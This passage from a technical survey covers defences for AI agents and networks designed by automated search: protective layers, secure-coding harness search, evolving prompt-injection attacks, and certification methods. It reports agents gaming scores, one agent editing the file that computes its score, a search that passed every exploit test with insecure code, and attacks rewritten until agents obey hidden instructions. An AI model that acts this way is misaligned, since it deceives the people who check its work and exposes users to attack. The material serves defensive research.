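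This doesn't necessarily conflict with the case for a separate layer for each model. In each domain, Li and colleagues' searches produced the same characteristic protection with all five models. All five finance layers, for instance, keep a record of trades to catch harmful combinations. The layers differed more in how they enforced their rules. Sonnet 4.6 could often judge a suspicious action itself when reminded that tool results are untrusted, whereas GLM-5 needed fixed checks that didn't depend on its judgment. Domain-specific protections may therefore transfer well between models, while the best level of strictness changes. Neither team reports a direct test, which would compare a borrowed layer with one searched for the new model.

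The evidence that layers transfer to new tasks is stronger. Li and colleagues searched for layers on AgentDojo, a test of indirect attacks, then used them unchanged on AgentDyn, which has unfamiliar tools and longer tasks. No attack succeeded, and the agents completed 75.0% of the tasks, slightly more than with no defence. Their version of CaMeL also stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but agents using it completed none of the tasks.

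### Both remedies at once

These methods combine the two remedies. They repair the agent after the search that designed it by adding a layer, but they use a second search to find that layer, so its quality depends on the second search's space, objective, scoring and data.

The objective matters because a layer can always become safer by blocking more. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, express the choice as the layer *H* that maximises

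$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_{\text{safe}}+\lambda\,J_{\text{util}}\big]$$

where *J*<sub>safe</sub> and *J*<sub>util</sub> measure safety and usefulness from 0 to 1, and λ sets their relative importance. Suppose an undefended agent has a safety of 0.5 and a usefulness of 0.9. With λ = 1, it scores 1.4 and beats an agent that refuses everything, which scores 1. With λ = 0.5, the undefended agent scores only 0.95, and refusing everything wins.

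The HARD search assigns each failure to the part of the layer that caused it and asks a language model for the smallest change that fixes it. On held-out tasks, direct attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time, indirect attacks 1.0%, attacks through a poisoned memory 6.7%, and attacks through a poisoned add-on 10.2%. The agents completed 92% to 95% of harmless tasks. The hand-written defences in the comparison allowed between 13% and 66% of attacks. HARD comes from a different group and uses different tests, so it is useful support for the general approach.

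A safety layer that is itself found by search may learn to permit things it should block if someone supplies misleading search tasks. Roesner and Kohno found a similar problem when the self-modifying agents they tested learned insecure behavior from a poisoned benchmark. The developer therefore has to protect the tasks and the judge used for the repair as carefully as those used for the original design.

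None of these experiments put a layer around a workflow designed by AFlow, so it is unclear how much of the lost safety such a layer could restore. Many of the checks in EvoSafeHarness apply to tool calls, but a workflow that writes malicious code can do harm without calling any tool. A layer might still help, because Agent-SafetyBench includes harm of this kind, and EvoSafeHarness reduced unsafe behaviour on that benchmark from 24.6% to 12.3% when no attacker was present.

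For the workflow that Shao and colleagues studied, the layer would need to check either the request before the first step or the code after the last one. With a check outside the workflow, the developer doesn't need to know which step causes the problem, and can keep the check if a later search rearranges the steps. The alternative is to include security in the score used to search for the agent.

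## Is it better to make safety part of the search for an agent?

AFlow's search produced a less safe workflow because its score counted only solved problems. A search can also score safety. Secure programming is a good test of this because a computer can check both whether code works and whether a particular attack on it succeeds. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of searching for a coding agent. On the tasks that guided the search, pursuing both goals together worked better than searching for each separately and combining the results. But about half of the security gain disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of task.

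### Two scores for each harness

In the main benchmark, SecRepoBench, the agent fills in a section of code removed from a real C or C++ project. The new code counts as working if it passes the project's unit tests, and as secure if it blocks a proof-of-concept exploit, a ready-made attack on a known vulnerability. The agent does not see the exploit while it writes.

A developer wants code that is both working and secure. If *f* is the share of tasks with working code and *s* the share with secure code, the share *b* with both must satisfy

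$$\max(0,\;f+s-1)\;\le\;b\;\le\;\min(f,s)$$

If 70% of the code works and 67% is secure, the share that both works and is secure could be as high as 67%, or as low as 37% if the two kinds of failure occur on different tasks.

The search still tracks the two rates separately because the language model that edits the harness uses them to identify which property failed. In the experiments, Gemini 3.6 Flash both edited the harness and wrote the code.

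### Reducing the larger shortfall

The simplest way to combine two rates is a weighted sum, but a sum lets a gain in one rate pay for a loss in the other. Yu and colleagues instead measure how far each rate falls short of the best value that any harness has reached so far. They judge a harness *H* by the larger of its two weighted shortfalls:

$$g(H)=\max\big\{\lambda_f\,(z_f-f(H)),\;\lambda_s\,(z_s-s(H))\big\}$$

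Here *z*<sub>f</sub> and *z*<sub>s</sub> are the best rates so far, the weights λ<sub>f</sub> and λ<sub>s</sub> add up to 1, and a lower *g* is better.

In an invented example, the best rates so far are 80% for working code and 90% for secure code. Candidate A reaches 80% and 60%, and candidate B reaches 70% and 68%. With equal weights of one half, A's weighted shortfalls from the best rates are 0 and 15 points, and B's are 5 and 11. Each candidate's score is its larger weighted shortfall, and lower is better, so the search keeps B with 11 over A with 15. An equally weighted sum of the rates would give A 70 and B 69, and the search would keep A.

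The search uses several pairs of weights at once and keeps the best harness for each pair. With weights of 0.8 for working code and 0.2 for security, A would score 6 and B 8, so A would be kept for that pair because lower scores are better. A new harness can replace the current one for at most two pairs, which makes it harder for one design to replace all the others. When the search ends, Yu and colleagues compare the lower of each harness's two rates and pick the harness for which it is highest.

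Their full method has two more parts. One labels every edit as general or specific to the benchmark. The other, a planner, puts together a different workflow for each task, adding steps such as a security audit where they seem useful.

### Results on the search tasks

The table shows how the eight methods did on the 30 SecRepoBench tasks that guided the search.

| Method | Working | Secure | Both |
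|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Search for security only | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| Merge a working-code prompt with a security prompt | 66.7% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Combine two separately searched harnesses | 60.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Search for working code only | 73.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Hard constraint on security | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Alternate between the two goals | 70.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
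| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Full method | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

Searching for security alone raised the security rate by ten points but did not increase the number of tasks with code that was both working and secure. With the full method, all the working code was also secure.

The hard constraint accepts a harness only if it reaches a minimum level of security. Yu and colleagues point out that this rule doesn't reward improvement above the minimum, so the search stops making progress on security once it gets there. A search can set a minimum and still reward further improvement. *SafeEvolve* (2026), for example, first rejects candidates that fall below any of a set of minimum scores, then ranks the rest on both safety and usefulness.

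With 30 tasks, each task is worth 3.3 percentage points. The full method achieved both properties on 23 tasks and the weighted sum on 21, a difference that could easily be luck. The full method's lead in security is more convincing, at 28 tasks to 22. The combined harnesses achieved both properties on 16 tasks.

Yu and colleagues describe each figure as the mean of three runs, but every figure in the table is a whole number of tasks out of 30. A mean of three runs would be a whole number only about a third of the time. The figures may come from single runs, in which case nobody knows how much they would change if the search ran again.

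The shortfall rule also isn't the main reason for the full method's success. With this rule but neither of its other two parts, the method reached 63.3%. Separating general edits from specific ones raised this to 66.7%, and adding the planner raised it to 76.7%. The comparison with other acceptance rules is still fair, because those versions also had both parts, but a developer who adopted only the shortfall rule should expect a smaller gain.

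Secure coding may also be an easy case for joint search. Yu and colleagues found that a better harness often improved both rates, and in a run that used only the shortfall rule, one harness was best on both. They say the most important next step is to test tasks where security and usefulness conflict.

### Is the combined harness a fair test of repairing afterwards?

In this experiment, the combined harness comes closest to adding safety after the search. It produced working code on only 60.0% of tasks, less than the harness made without a search. Merging prompts improved the result by only one task.

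However, it only roughly approximates a repair made after the search. The two harnesses were developed separately, each with its own prompts and control flow, so they could easily interfere with each other. A developer who repairs a finished agent would normally fit the repair to that agent, as Li and colleagues did with their protective layers.

Yu and colleagues didn't test a protective layer. They say they had no outside checker able to veto insecure code, and that a strong one would make it hard to tell what the search itself had contributed. Blocking insecure C code is also harder than blocking a suspicious payment. A layer can compare a payment with what the user asked for, but it has to recognise a vulnerability in code without seeing the exploit.

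Alternating between the goals arguably resembles a fitted repair more closely, since each round of security edits starts from a harness that earlier rounds had improved for working code. It tied with the weighted sum. This suggests that combining separately built harnesses caused much of the trouble, and that adding security in a later step need not fail. The experiment is evidence that joint search is better than a crude combination, but it provides little evidence about how joint search compares with a well-made layer.

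### How much security survives on new tasks

Yu and colleagues held out two further sets of 30 tasks, one with the same types of crash as the search tasks and the other with types that did not appear in the search tasks. They ran the same experiment on BaxBench, where the agent writes the complete server side of a web application, with 28 tasks in each set.

The next table gives the rise in the security rate, in percentage points, over the harness with no search. The share kept is the rise on unfamiliar tasks divided by the rise on search tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and Meta-Harness are the published search systems described earlier, but here they optimise new scores.

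| Search | SecRepoBench: search tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Share kept | BaxBench: search tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +36.6 | +20.0 | 55% | +21.4 | +10.7 | 50% |
| Meta-Harness, both goals | +16.6 | +3.3 | 20% | +14.3 | +3.6 | 25% |
| Meta-Harness, security only | +13.3 | +3.3 | 25% | +17.9 | +3.6 | 20% |
| DGM, both goals in one score | +20.0 | 0.0 | 0% | +10.7 | +3.6 | 34% |
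| Meta-Harness, working code only | +3.3 | −3.4 | none | +3.6 | −7.1 | none |

The full method kept the largest share of its gains on both benchmarks, but the percentages are based on very few tasks. On BaxBench, it gained six tasks during the search and kept three, while each competing method that optimised security kept one. The SecRepoBench result is stronger, because the full method gained six unfamiliar tasks while the competing methods gained one or none.

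Searching only for working code left the agent slightly less secure on unfamiliar tasks than it was before the search. The drop is one task on SecRepoBench and two on BaxBench, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is in the same direction as the result of the AFlow experiment by Shao and colleagues.

DGM's gain on SecRepoBench disappeared even on new tasks with familiar types of crash. Yu and colleagues found that this was because several versions had the search tasks written into their code. One treated every bug as an attempt to read past the end of a block of memory in a particular piece of text-decoding code. This was right often enough to raise the score during the search but useless elsewhere.

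To prevent this, the full method uses a language model to judge, before each edit, whether the agent could discover the relevant fact while working on a task. If it could, the edit must describe how to find the fact instead of stating it. A separate operation searches the general part of the harness for facts about the benchmark and moves or rewrites them.

Making safety part of the search seems to help. Yu and colleagues evolved a harness on SecRepoBench and tested the general part of it on BaxBench, where it produced working and secure code on 57.1% of tasks, compared with 42.9% for the original harness. When they evolved a harness on BaxBench and tested it on SecRepoBench in the same way, the rate was 70.0%, compared with 46.7% for the original. The harnesses from Meta-Harness did worse than the original in both tests.

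Some of the gain could come from extra computation. On BaxBench, the searched harness used about 63,000 tokens (units of text that the model reads or writes) per task, twice as many as the original. Yu and colleagues don't report how well the original could do with that many tokens. Simple repetition can beat a search, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, letting the model make five attempts and choose one gave an average success rate of 72.3%. A searched harness reached 67.4%, slightly below the 68.2% of the harness it started from. They also found that the improvements carried over poorly to held-out tasks. They measured ability, not security, but a security search with more steps could benefit from repetition in the same way.

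Good results on held-out tasks can also mislead if those tasks share a quirk with the search tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark in which the same artefact appeared in the search, validation and test tasks, so a harness could exploit it and still do well on the test. In another benchmark, the gain on held-out tasks seems to have come from knowledge of the benchmark that the stronger language model included when it wrote the harness. Testing a harness on a different benchmark, as Yu and colleagues did, is better than holding back more tasks of the same kind.

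### A perfect score for insecure code

One variant of the search scored 100% on every measure, with code that worked on all 30 search tasks and blocked all 30 exploits. But when Yu and colleagues read the code, they found it was not secure.

This variant had two changes. The language model that edited the harness could read the raw error messages from the grading program, and the search accepted any new harness that produced at least as much working code as its parent. Nobody had tampered with the grading program, and the exploits really ran, but the search accepted harnesses based on their results on the same tasks whose error messages it used to improve them.

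Yu and colleagues don't say exactly how insecure code blocked every exploit. A plausible explanation is that the error messages revealed how each exploit worked, so the harness could learn to block that attack without fixing the underlying vulnerability. The exploits are only a sample of possible attacks, and once the search has access to them, passing the test is weak evidence that the code can withstand others.

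A second experiment also produced 100% on every measure, but for a different reason. Yu and colleagues deliberately removed the protections around the grading files, and the agent went straight to the file that computes the score and edited it, so the result was meaningless.

Locking the grading files would have prevented the second failure but not the first, which happened with all the protections in place. To catch the first, a developer needs tasks that the search has never used.

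### Keeping the score out of reach

In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues let the search rewrite any part of the harness but nothing that scores it. Each test runs in an isolated container that has no network access and does not contain the held-out tasks or the reference solutions. The system copies the grading files before every edit and restores them afterwards, so any tampering is undone before the next test.

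The search must not be able to read or change the held-out tasks. If it can read them, or if a developer uses their results to choose between harnesses, they become search tasks and can no longer show whether a harness has merely adapted to its tests. Even without gaming, the best of many scores is likely to be partly luck, so the winning harness needs to be tested again on new tasks.

*Evo-Bench* (2026) restricts access to answers and scores slightly differently. The model that edits the harness has access to the expected answers and scores on validation tasks, which it needs to diagnose failures. The agent that attempts the tasks gets a copy without the answers. The held-out test begins only after the harness is final, and the editing model receives none of the results.

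Another safeguard is to put the grading tests into the agent's environment only after the agent has finished, as Xu (2026) does in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*. Xu also limits how many lines each edit can add, because harnesses in early runs without a limit had collected patterns that fitted only individual tasks.

These precautions are necessary because agents do cheat. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that agents found expected answers in files left over from earlier tests. The developers noticed because the agents passed a test case that was impossible to pass honestly. They had included that case by accident, but other developers could include a few on purpose. In the same project, a change of wording raised the score a language model gave an agent without making the agent better at finding defects. A safety search that uses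 a language model as judge could likewise reward reassuring words.

A search doesn't always make agents more inclined to cheat. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used separate signals for the agent's own work and for the search that improved the agent. On 38 held-out programming problems, the original agent gamed its score 55% of the time, a later version 39% and a still later one 32%. An agent designed by people gamed its score 39% of the time. The search never measured cheating, so it is unclear which edits caused the improvement or whether another search would produce it again.

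### Evolving the attacks as well

A search can overfit to a fixed set of exploits, so another option is to keep generating new ones. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for indirect prompt injection.

The method has three stages. The first searches for harnesses that resist the benchmark's own attacks. The second takes cases that a harness handled safely and has a language model rewrite the hidden instructions until they work. It keeps a new attack only if the agent obeys the hidden instructions and still completes the user's task, so an attack that merely breaks the agent doesn't count. The third stage resumes the search for harnesses with the successful attacks added to the tests.

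A harness can have descendants only if it keeps at least 80% of the original harness's successes on each measure of usefulness. This stops the search from improving safety through refusals. The original completed 27 of 60 ordinary tasks, so every parent must complete at least 22. Small losses can't build up over generations because each harness is compared with the original. This is a hard constraint, like the one that did poorly in the secure-coding experiment, but it applies to usefulness and lets the search keep improving security.

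Among the harnesses that qualify, the search has to choose which to edit next. For each measure, it draws a plausible success rate at random from the distribution

$$\tilde p\sim\mathrm{Beta}(k+1,\;n-k+1)$$

where *k* is the number of successes in *n* cases. It discards any harness that another one beats or equals on every measure, and picks at random from the rest. A harness that did slightly worse by chance therefore still gets a turn, and the search can return to an older design when newer ones disappoint. In a test with 128 edits, this approach lowered the attack success rate to 9.3%. Always editing the latest version got no lower than 28.0%, and the final version was back up at 44.1%.

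The harness can't change the benchmark, the tools or the grading program. It can make at most 16 calls to the language model per task, including any for planning or checking, so the search can't gain by using more.

The table gives the results on the AgentDyn benchmark. The search used GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model. Wang, Liu and colleagues then used the finished harness with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B without searching again.

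| Model and harness | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, original | 282 of 560 (50.4%) | 27 of 60 | 202 of 560 |
| GPT-4o-mini, evolved | 17 of 560 (3.0%) | 28 of 60 | 219 of 560 |
| Qwen3.5, original | 180 of 560 (32.1%) | 41 of 60 | 341 of 560 |
| Qwen3.5, evolved | 5 of 560 (0.9%) | 39 of 60 | 355 of 560 |

With both models, the harness stopped nearly all the attacks with little or no drop in completed tasks. No hand-written defence in the comparison let so few attacks through while completing as many tasks under attack. The results were weaker on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers a wider range of unsafe behaviour. There the share of unsafe responses from a small Qwen model fell from 82.6% to 62.0%, and its helpfulness fell from 54.8% to 48.3%.

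To find out whether the evolved attacks had helped, the researchers ran a second search without them, from the same starting point and with the same budget. They considered only harnesses at least as useful as the chosen one on all three measures. Of these, the best harness from the search with evolved attacks let through 17 of 560 attacks, while the best from the search without them let through 146.

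That contrast probably exaggerates the benefit, because the winning harness, which came from the search with the new attacks, also set the standard of usefulness. With only the 80% requirement, the search with new attacks found four harnesses that let through 32 attacks or fewer, and the other search found one. Attacks generated by simple fixed rules also led to a harness with a 3.0% attack success rate, though it was less useful. The evolved attacks seem to have helped the search preserve usefulness more than they lowered the final attack rate.

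The study also doesn't describe a held-out set of tasks. The 3.0% comes from the same benchmark that guided the search, and the Qwen3.5 test used the same tasks with a different model. A program checked some of the harnesses for text copied from the benchmark, which would catch crude memorisation but not the subtler kind that Yu and colleagues found. Given the loss of security in their experiment, it would be unwise to expect 3.0% on new tasks.

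The new attacks give a better idea of how much vulnerability remains. Of the 82 that the search used, between 54 and 66 succeeded against each of three earlier harnesses. Against the harness that did so well with Qwen3.5, 15 of the 82 (18%) still succeeded, compared with 0.9% of the benchmark's own attacks. These 82 are unusually effective, because each had already succeeded against at least one harness, but the search had also seen them in advance.

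## What can each remedy guarantee once the system is in use?

After repairing a model or searching for a better one, a developer usually judges the result by attacking it. Attacks can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that there are none. For that, the developer needs a certificate, which is a proof that a model's answer on a given input will stay the same if the input is altered by no more than a stated amount. Some methods can certify a finished model, whatever its architecture. A search can also help by allowing only layers that limit how much small changes in the input can affect the output.

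### What a failed attack leaves open

An image counts as robust under PGD if PGD fails to change the model's answer. PGD follows the gradient from a limited number of starting points, so it may miss a harmful alteration that lies within the limit. Accuracy under PGD is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst permitted change. Certificates give a lower bound, because a method may fail to prove that an image is safe even when it is:

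$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under PGD}$$

If a model still classifies 48 of 100 images correctly under a PGD attack and the developer can certify 36 of them (invented numbers), the model is robust on between 36 and 48 of the images.

Accuracy under one attack can be a very loose upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack. The ABanditNAS design kept 81% accuracy under FGSM but only 16% under AutoAttack, and a stronger attack might lower it further. Adversarial training has a similar limit. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that it can only approximate the worst alteration of each image, so the loss it minimises is lower than the true worst-case loss.

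A certificate proves that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If a model mistakes a cat for a dog and that answer has a certificate, the model is guaranteed to make the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the images that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate. Developers need the true labels to calculate it, so they can measure it on a test set but not for a single answer in use.

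### Certifying any architecture by voting

Randomized smoothing works with any network, so a developer can add it after any search. It replaces the network *f* with a smoothed classifier *g*:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$$

*g* returns the class that *f* chooses most often when random noise η alters every colour value. The noise level σ is measured on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

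Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, estimate them by voting. Their program runs 100 noisy copies of the image through *f* to guess the winning class, then runs 100,000 new copies and counts the votes for that class. From the count, it calculates a lower bound *p* on the true probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high. If *p* is above one half, the program returns the class and a certified radius:

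$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Otherwise the program abstains.

To prove this formula, Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would be the easiest to fool while still producing the same votes. It turns out to be one that splits the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's alteration δ. Even for that classifier, the winning class keeps a vote share of at least

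$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big)$$

With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the winner keeps at least 68% of the vote after an alteration of length 0.2. At a length of 0.32, the guaranteed share falls to 50% and the certificate ends.

That length is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so changing all of them by the same amount *t* gives a length of about 55.4*t*. A radius of 0.32 therefore allows every value to change by only about 1.5/255. An attacker who changes a single value could move it by about 82/255 without leaving the certified region. The usual PGD limit of 8/255 per value permits lengths of up to 1.74, more than five times the radius.

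Running more copies barely increases the radius. Even if the classifier assigned all 100,000 copies to the same class, the radius would be only 0.95, or about 4.4/255 per value. Certifying 8/255 at this noise level would take about four trillion copies, all assigned to the same class. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3, their best result was 12%, with ordinary accuracy down to 44%.

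The theorem holds however the developer trained *f*. But a network trained without noisy images will classify them badly and split its votes among classes, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Smoothing a searched design usually requires retraining it too, but the search doesn't have to run again.

Certification is also slow. It took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, or about 42 hours for the test set of 10,000. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so as many as ten of the 10,000 could be expected to be wrong.

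A developer who needs an answer but not a radius can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force the program to abstain, even inside the certified radius, by pushing the vote close to a tie.

### Proving that one trained network is safe

Formal verification does not change the network. The developer gives a program the trained network, an input and a limit on how much the input may be altered, and the program tries to prove that no alteration within that limit changes the network's answer. The program may find a proof, find an alteration that changes the answer, or run out of time.

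The leading tools bound what each part of the network can output. For example, if the input *z* to a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, can be anything from −1 to 3, the tool replaces the ReLU's bent graph with a region between straight lines, whose upper edge is ¾(*z* + 1). This region is easy to calculate with, but it includes outputs the ReLU can't produce. At *z* = 0, it allows an output of 0.75 when the true output is 0. If the resulting bounds are too loose to prove the property, the tool splits the problem into two cases, *z* below zero and *z* above zero, because the ReLU is exactly a straight line in each.

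Each split on an undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided ReLUs could produce about a billion cases. Brau and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives a good idea of the current limits. The table shows four CIFAR-10 networks that their developers trained specifically to make proofs easier. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images.

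| Network | Limit | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

These proofs come with a large loss of accuracy. The best design in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues correctly classified 79.4% of unaltered images and 48.2% under PGD attack at 8/255. The two networks built for the same limit are more than 20 points less accurate on unaltered images, but about 35% of their answers at that limit are provably both correct and stable.

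Because of the time-outs, the true robust accuracy at 2/255 is known only to lie between 66.0% and 72.6% for the ordinary CNN-7 and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide version. The wide network could be the more robust of the two, but a search that scored designs by certified accuracy would reject it. Such a search would partly reward designs for being easy to analyse. The ReluSplitter benchmark shows that a network can be rewritten to be harder to verify while still computing exactly the same function.

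The competition also included VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, with tasks that ranged from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 colour values. Its vision transformers were much smaller, with two or three layers and roughly 70,000 weights, and had to withstand changes of only 1/255.

A developer also has to trust the verifier. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks and gave one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such results. It is sensible to check important results with a second, independent tool. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

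Rounding causes a further problem because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds every calculation. Ladner and colleagues warn that an input very close to the boundary between classes may change class when the software performs the same calculation slightly differently.

A small change is harder to define for text. The safeNLP benchmark converts each sentence into 30 numbers and draws a box around the results for several rewordings of it. The verifier then tries to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The benchmark's designers suggest using such classifiers to screen inputs to larger language systems, which would suit a protective layer around an agent. However, the proof covers only the box, and an attacker may find a rewording that falls outside it.

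### What a search can build in

A search can guarantee something about every design it might choose if it restricts the search space to suitable layers. The relevant property is the Lipschitz constant λ, the measure of sensitivity that RACL uses. When layers run one after another, their constants multiply:

$$\lambda(f_K\circ\cdots\circ f_1)\;\le\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\lambda(f_k)$$

If every permitted layer has a constant of at most 1, any chain of those layers does too. If the limit is noticeably higher than 1, the bound still exists but grows with every layer until it is nearly useless.

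How layers are joined also affects the network's Lipschitz constant. A DARTS node adds its two inputs, and if both carry the same signal, the sum changes twice as fast as either. If each of 20 cells doubled the constant, the network's constant could exceed a million. Averaging the inputs keeps it at 1, so a search space designed for certificates would have to change how nodes combine their inputs.

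The layers must also keep their bounds during the final training. RACL, the search by Dong and colleagues, estimates the constants from the weights in its supernet, but the developer then discards those weights and trains new ones. The wiring does not prevent the new weights from having much larger constants. A layer that enforces its own limit avoids this problem because the limit holds for any weights that training can reach.

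Even with a bounded constant λ, the size of the certificate depends on the margin (the gap between the two highest scores) that training produces. As in the earlier formula, the radius is the margin divided by √2 times λ. With λ = 1, a margin of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.35, while a margin of 0.05 gives only 0.035.

*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports a network with a constant of 1 that scored over 90% on CIFAR-10 but had a certified accuracy of 0% at a radius of 36/255, or 0.14. By the formula above, essentially all its margins on correctly classified images must have been below 0.2. The search space can guarantee that a certificate exists for every image where one class scores higher than the rest, but only training can make the certified radius large enough to be useful.

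These certificates take little compute, because one pass through the network gives both the answer and the radius, whereas smoothing takes 100,000 passes. It has been hard to build accurate networks from such restricted parts. Multiplying the constants usually overstates how sensitive a network is, unless each layer nearly preserves the distances between its inputs. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, prove that a convolution that filters each channel separately and wraps the image round at its edges preserves every distance only if it simply shifts the image, possibly reversing the signs. They therefore replaced convolutions with shifts.

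*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) explains that attention, the central operation in transformers, has no Lipschitz bound in its usual form. A search space limited to networks with such a bound would therefore have to leave out standard attention. Even so, Hu and colleagues trained Lipschitz-bounded networks with one to two billion weights on ImageNet, while most earlier ones had no more than 32 million.

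### The theorem behind NAS-RobBench-201

Wu and colleagues also proved a theorem about the networks in a search space. It limits the average error on new data, so it isn't a certificate for any particular image. For a network with *L* layers, trained on *N* examples, the bound on the error under attack is

$$\tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{L^2\,y^\top\tilde K^{-1}y}{N}}\right)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

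with probability at least 1 − δ over the random starting weights. The *O* notation hides constant factors, and the tilde hides logarithmic ones. The vector *y* lists the correct labels as +1 or −1.

The matrix *K̃* depends on the architecture. Each entry measures how similarly the network's outputs on two training examples respond to small changes in the starting weights. If the similarity is high, training on one example also changes the output on the other. The bound is small when examples with high similarity tend to have the same label.

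If β is the share of the training loss that comes from attacked examples, the matrix is

$$\tilde K=(1-\beta)^2\hat K_{\rho}+\beta(1-\beta)\big(\bar K_{2\rho}+\bar K_{2\rho}^{\top}\big)+\beta^2\hat K_{2\rho}$$

*K̂*<sub>ρ</sub> compares examples after one attack with limit ρ, *K̂*<sub>2ρ</sub> compares them after two attacks in a row, and *K̄*<sub>2ρ</sub> compares examples attacked once with examples attacked twice. With purely adversarial training, β is 1 and only the last term remains. The bound on ordinary error has the same form, with one fewer attack at each point.

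The theorem covers fully connected networks in which the search chooses the activation functions and skip connections. A corollary extends it to convolutional networks in which the search also chooses the filter size. Both results assume two classes, inputs of length 1 and activation functions with bounded Lipschitz constants. Training must use a small step size and a new example at each step, and the final weights must come from a step picked at random. The network must also be wider than a threshold that depends on the data, the depth and the attack.

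A developer can't use the theorem to calculate a percentage for a real model because of its hidden constants. The proof applies to very wide networks whose behaviour stays close to linear in the weights during training, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this can't fully explain why real networks succeed. Their analysis doesn't cover transformers. As stated, the theorem bounds error under the attack used in training, which is the worst-case error only if that attack always finds the worst alteration.

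More data doesn't necessarily make the bound useful, either. Wu and colleagues note that *y*<sup>⊤</sup>*K̃*<sup>−1</sup>*y* is at most *N* divided by the smallest eigenvalue of *K̃*. If the expression is close to that limit, the *N* cancels and the first term stops shrinking as the training set grows.

The theory may be more useful for ranking candidates before training. In the benchmark, scores based on attacked examples predicted accuracy after adversarial training better than scores based on clean examples did. This is evidence that the search could use less compute, but the selected model would still need testing.

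### The price of choosing among many candidates

How far luck can inflate the winner's score depends on how many candidates the developer compares. Suppose they have *k* finished models and test them all on *n* examples, drawn independently from the same source as future inputs. For one model with true accuracy *a* and measured accuracy *â*, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big[|\hat a-a|\ge t\big]\le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

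The chance of an error this large in at least one of the *k* models is at most *k* times as great. Setting 2*k*e<sup>−2*nt*²</sup> equal to δ and solving for *t* gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the estimation error is at most 4.3 percentage points for one model. For a thousand models, the bound is 7.3 points and holds for all of them at once, including the one selected. The developer can therefore compare many models with only a modest increase in the bound, as long as the list of models was complete before anyone looked at the test examples.

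A search that learns from those examples breaks this condition. It uses earlier scores to create new candidates, so *k* has to be the number of models it could have produced, not just the number it tested. In the extreme case, it could write a program that stores the 1,000 correct answers, scores 100% and fails on everything else. The coding agent that blocked every exploit while writing insecure code had a similar problem.

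For an architecture search, the developer can still use the size of the search space as *k*, provided the test examples are not used to train the weights. With the 10<sup>18</sup> designs of DARTS and 1,000 test examples, the error bound is 15 points. A harness can contain almost any text or code, so *k* is too large for the bound to be useful.

A fresh held-out set restores the guarantee. The search has already picked one model, so *k* is 1 and the error returns to 4.3 points. If the developer tests five finalists on the fresh set and picks the best, *k* is 5 and the error is 5.1 points. If they revise the model after seeing the result, they need another fresh set.

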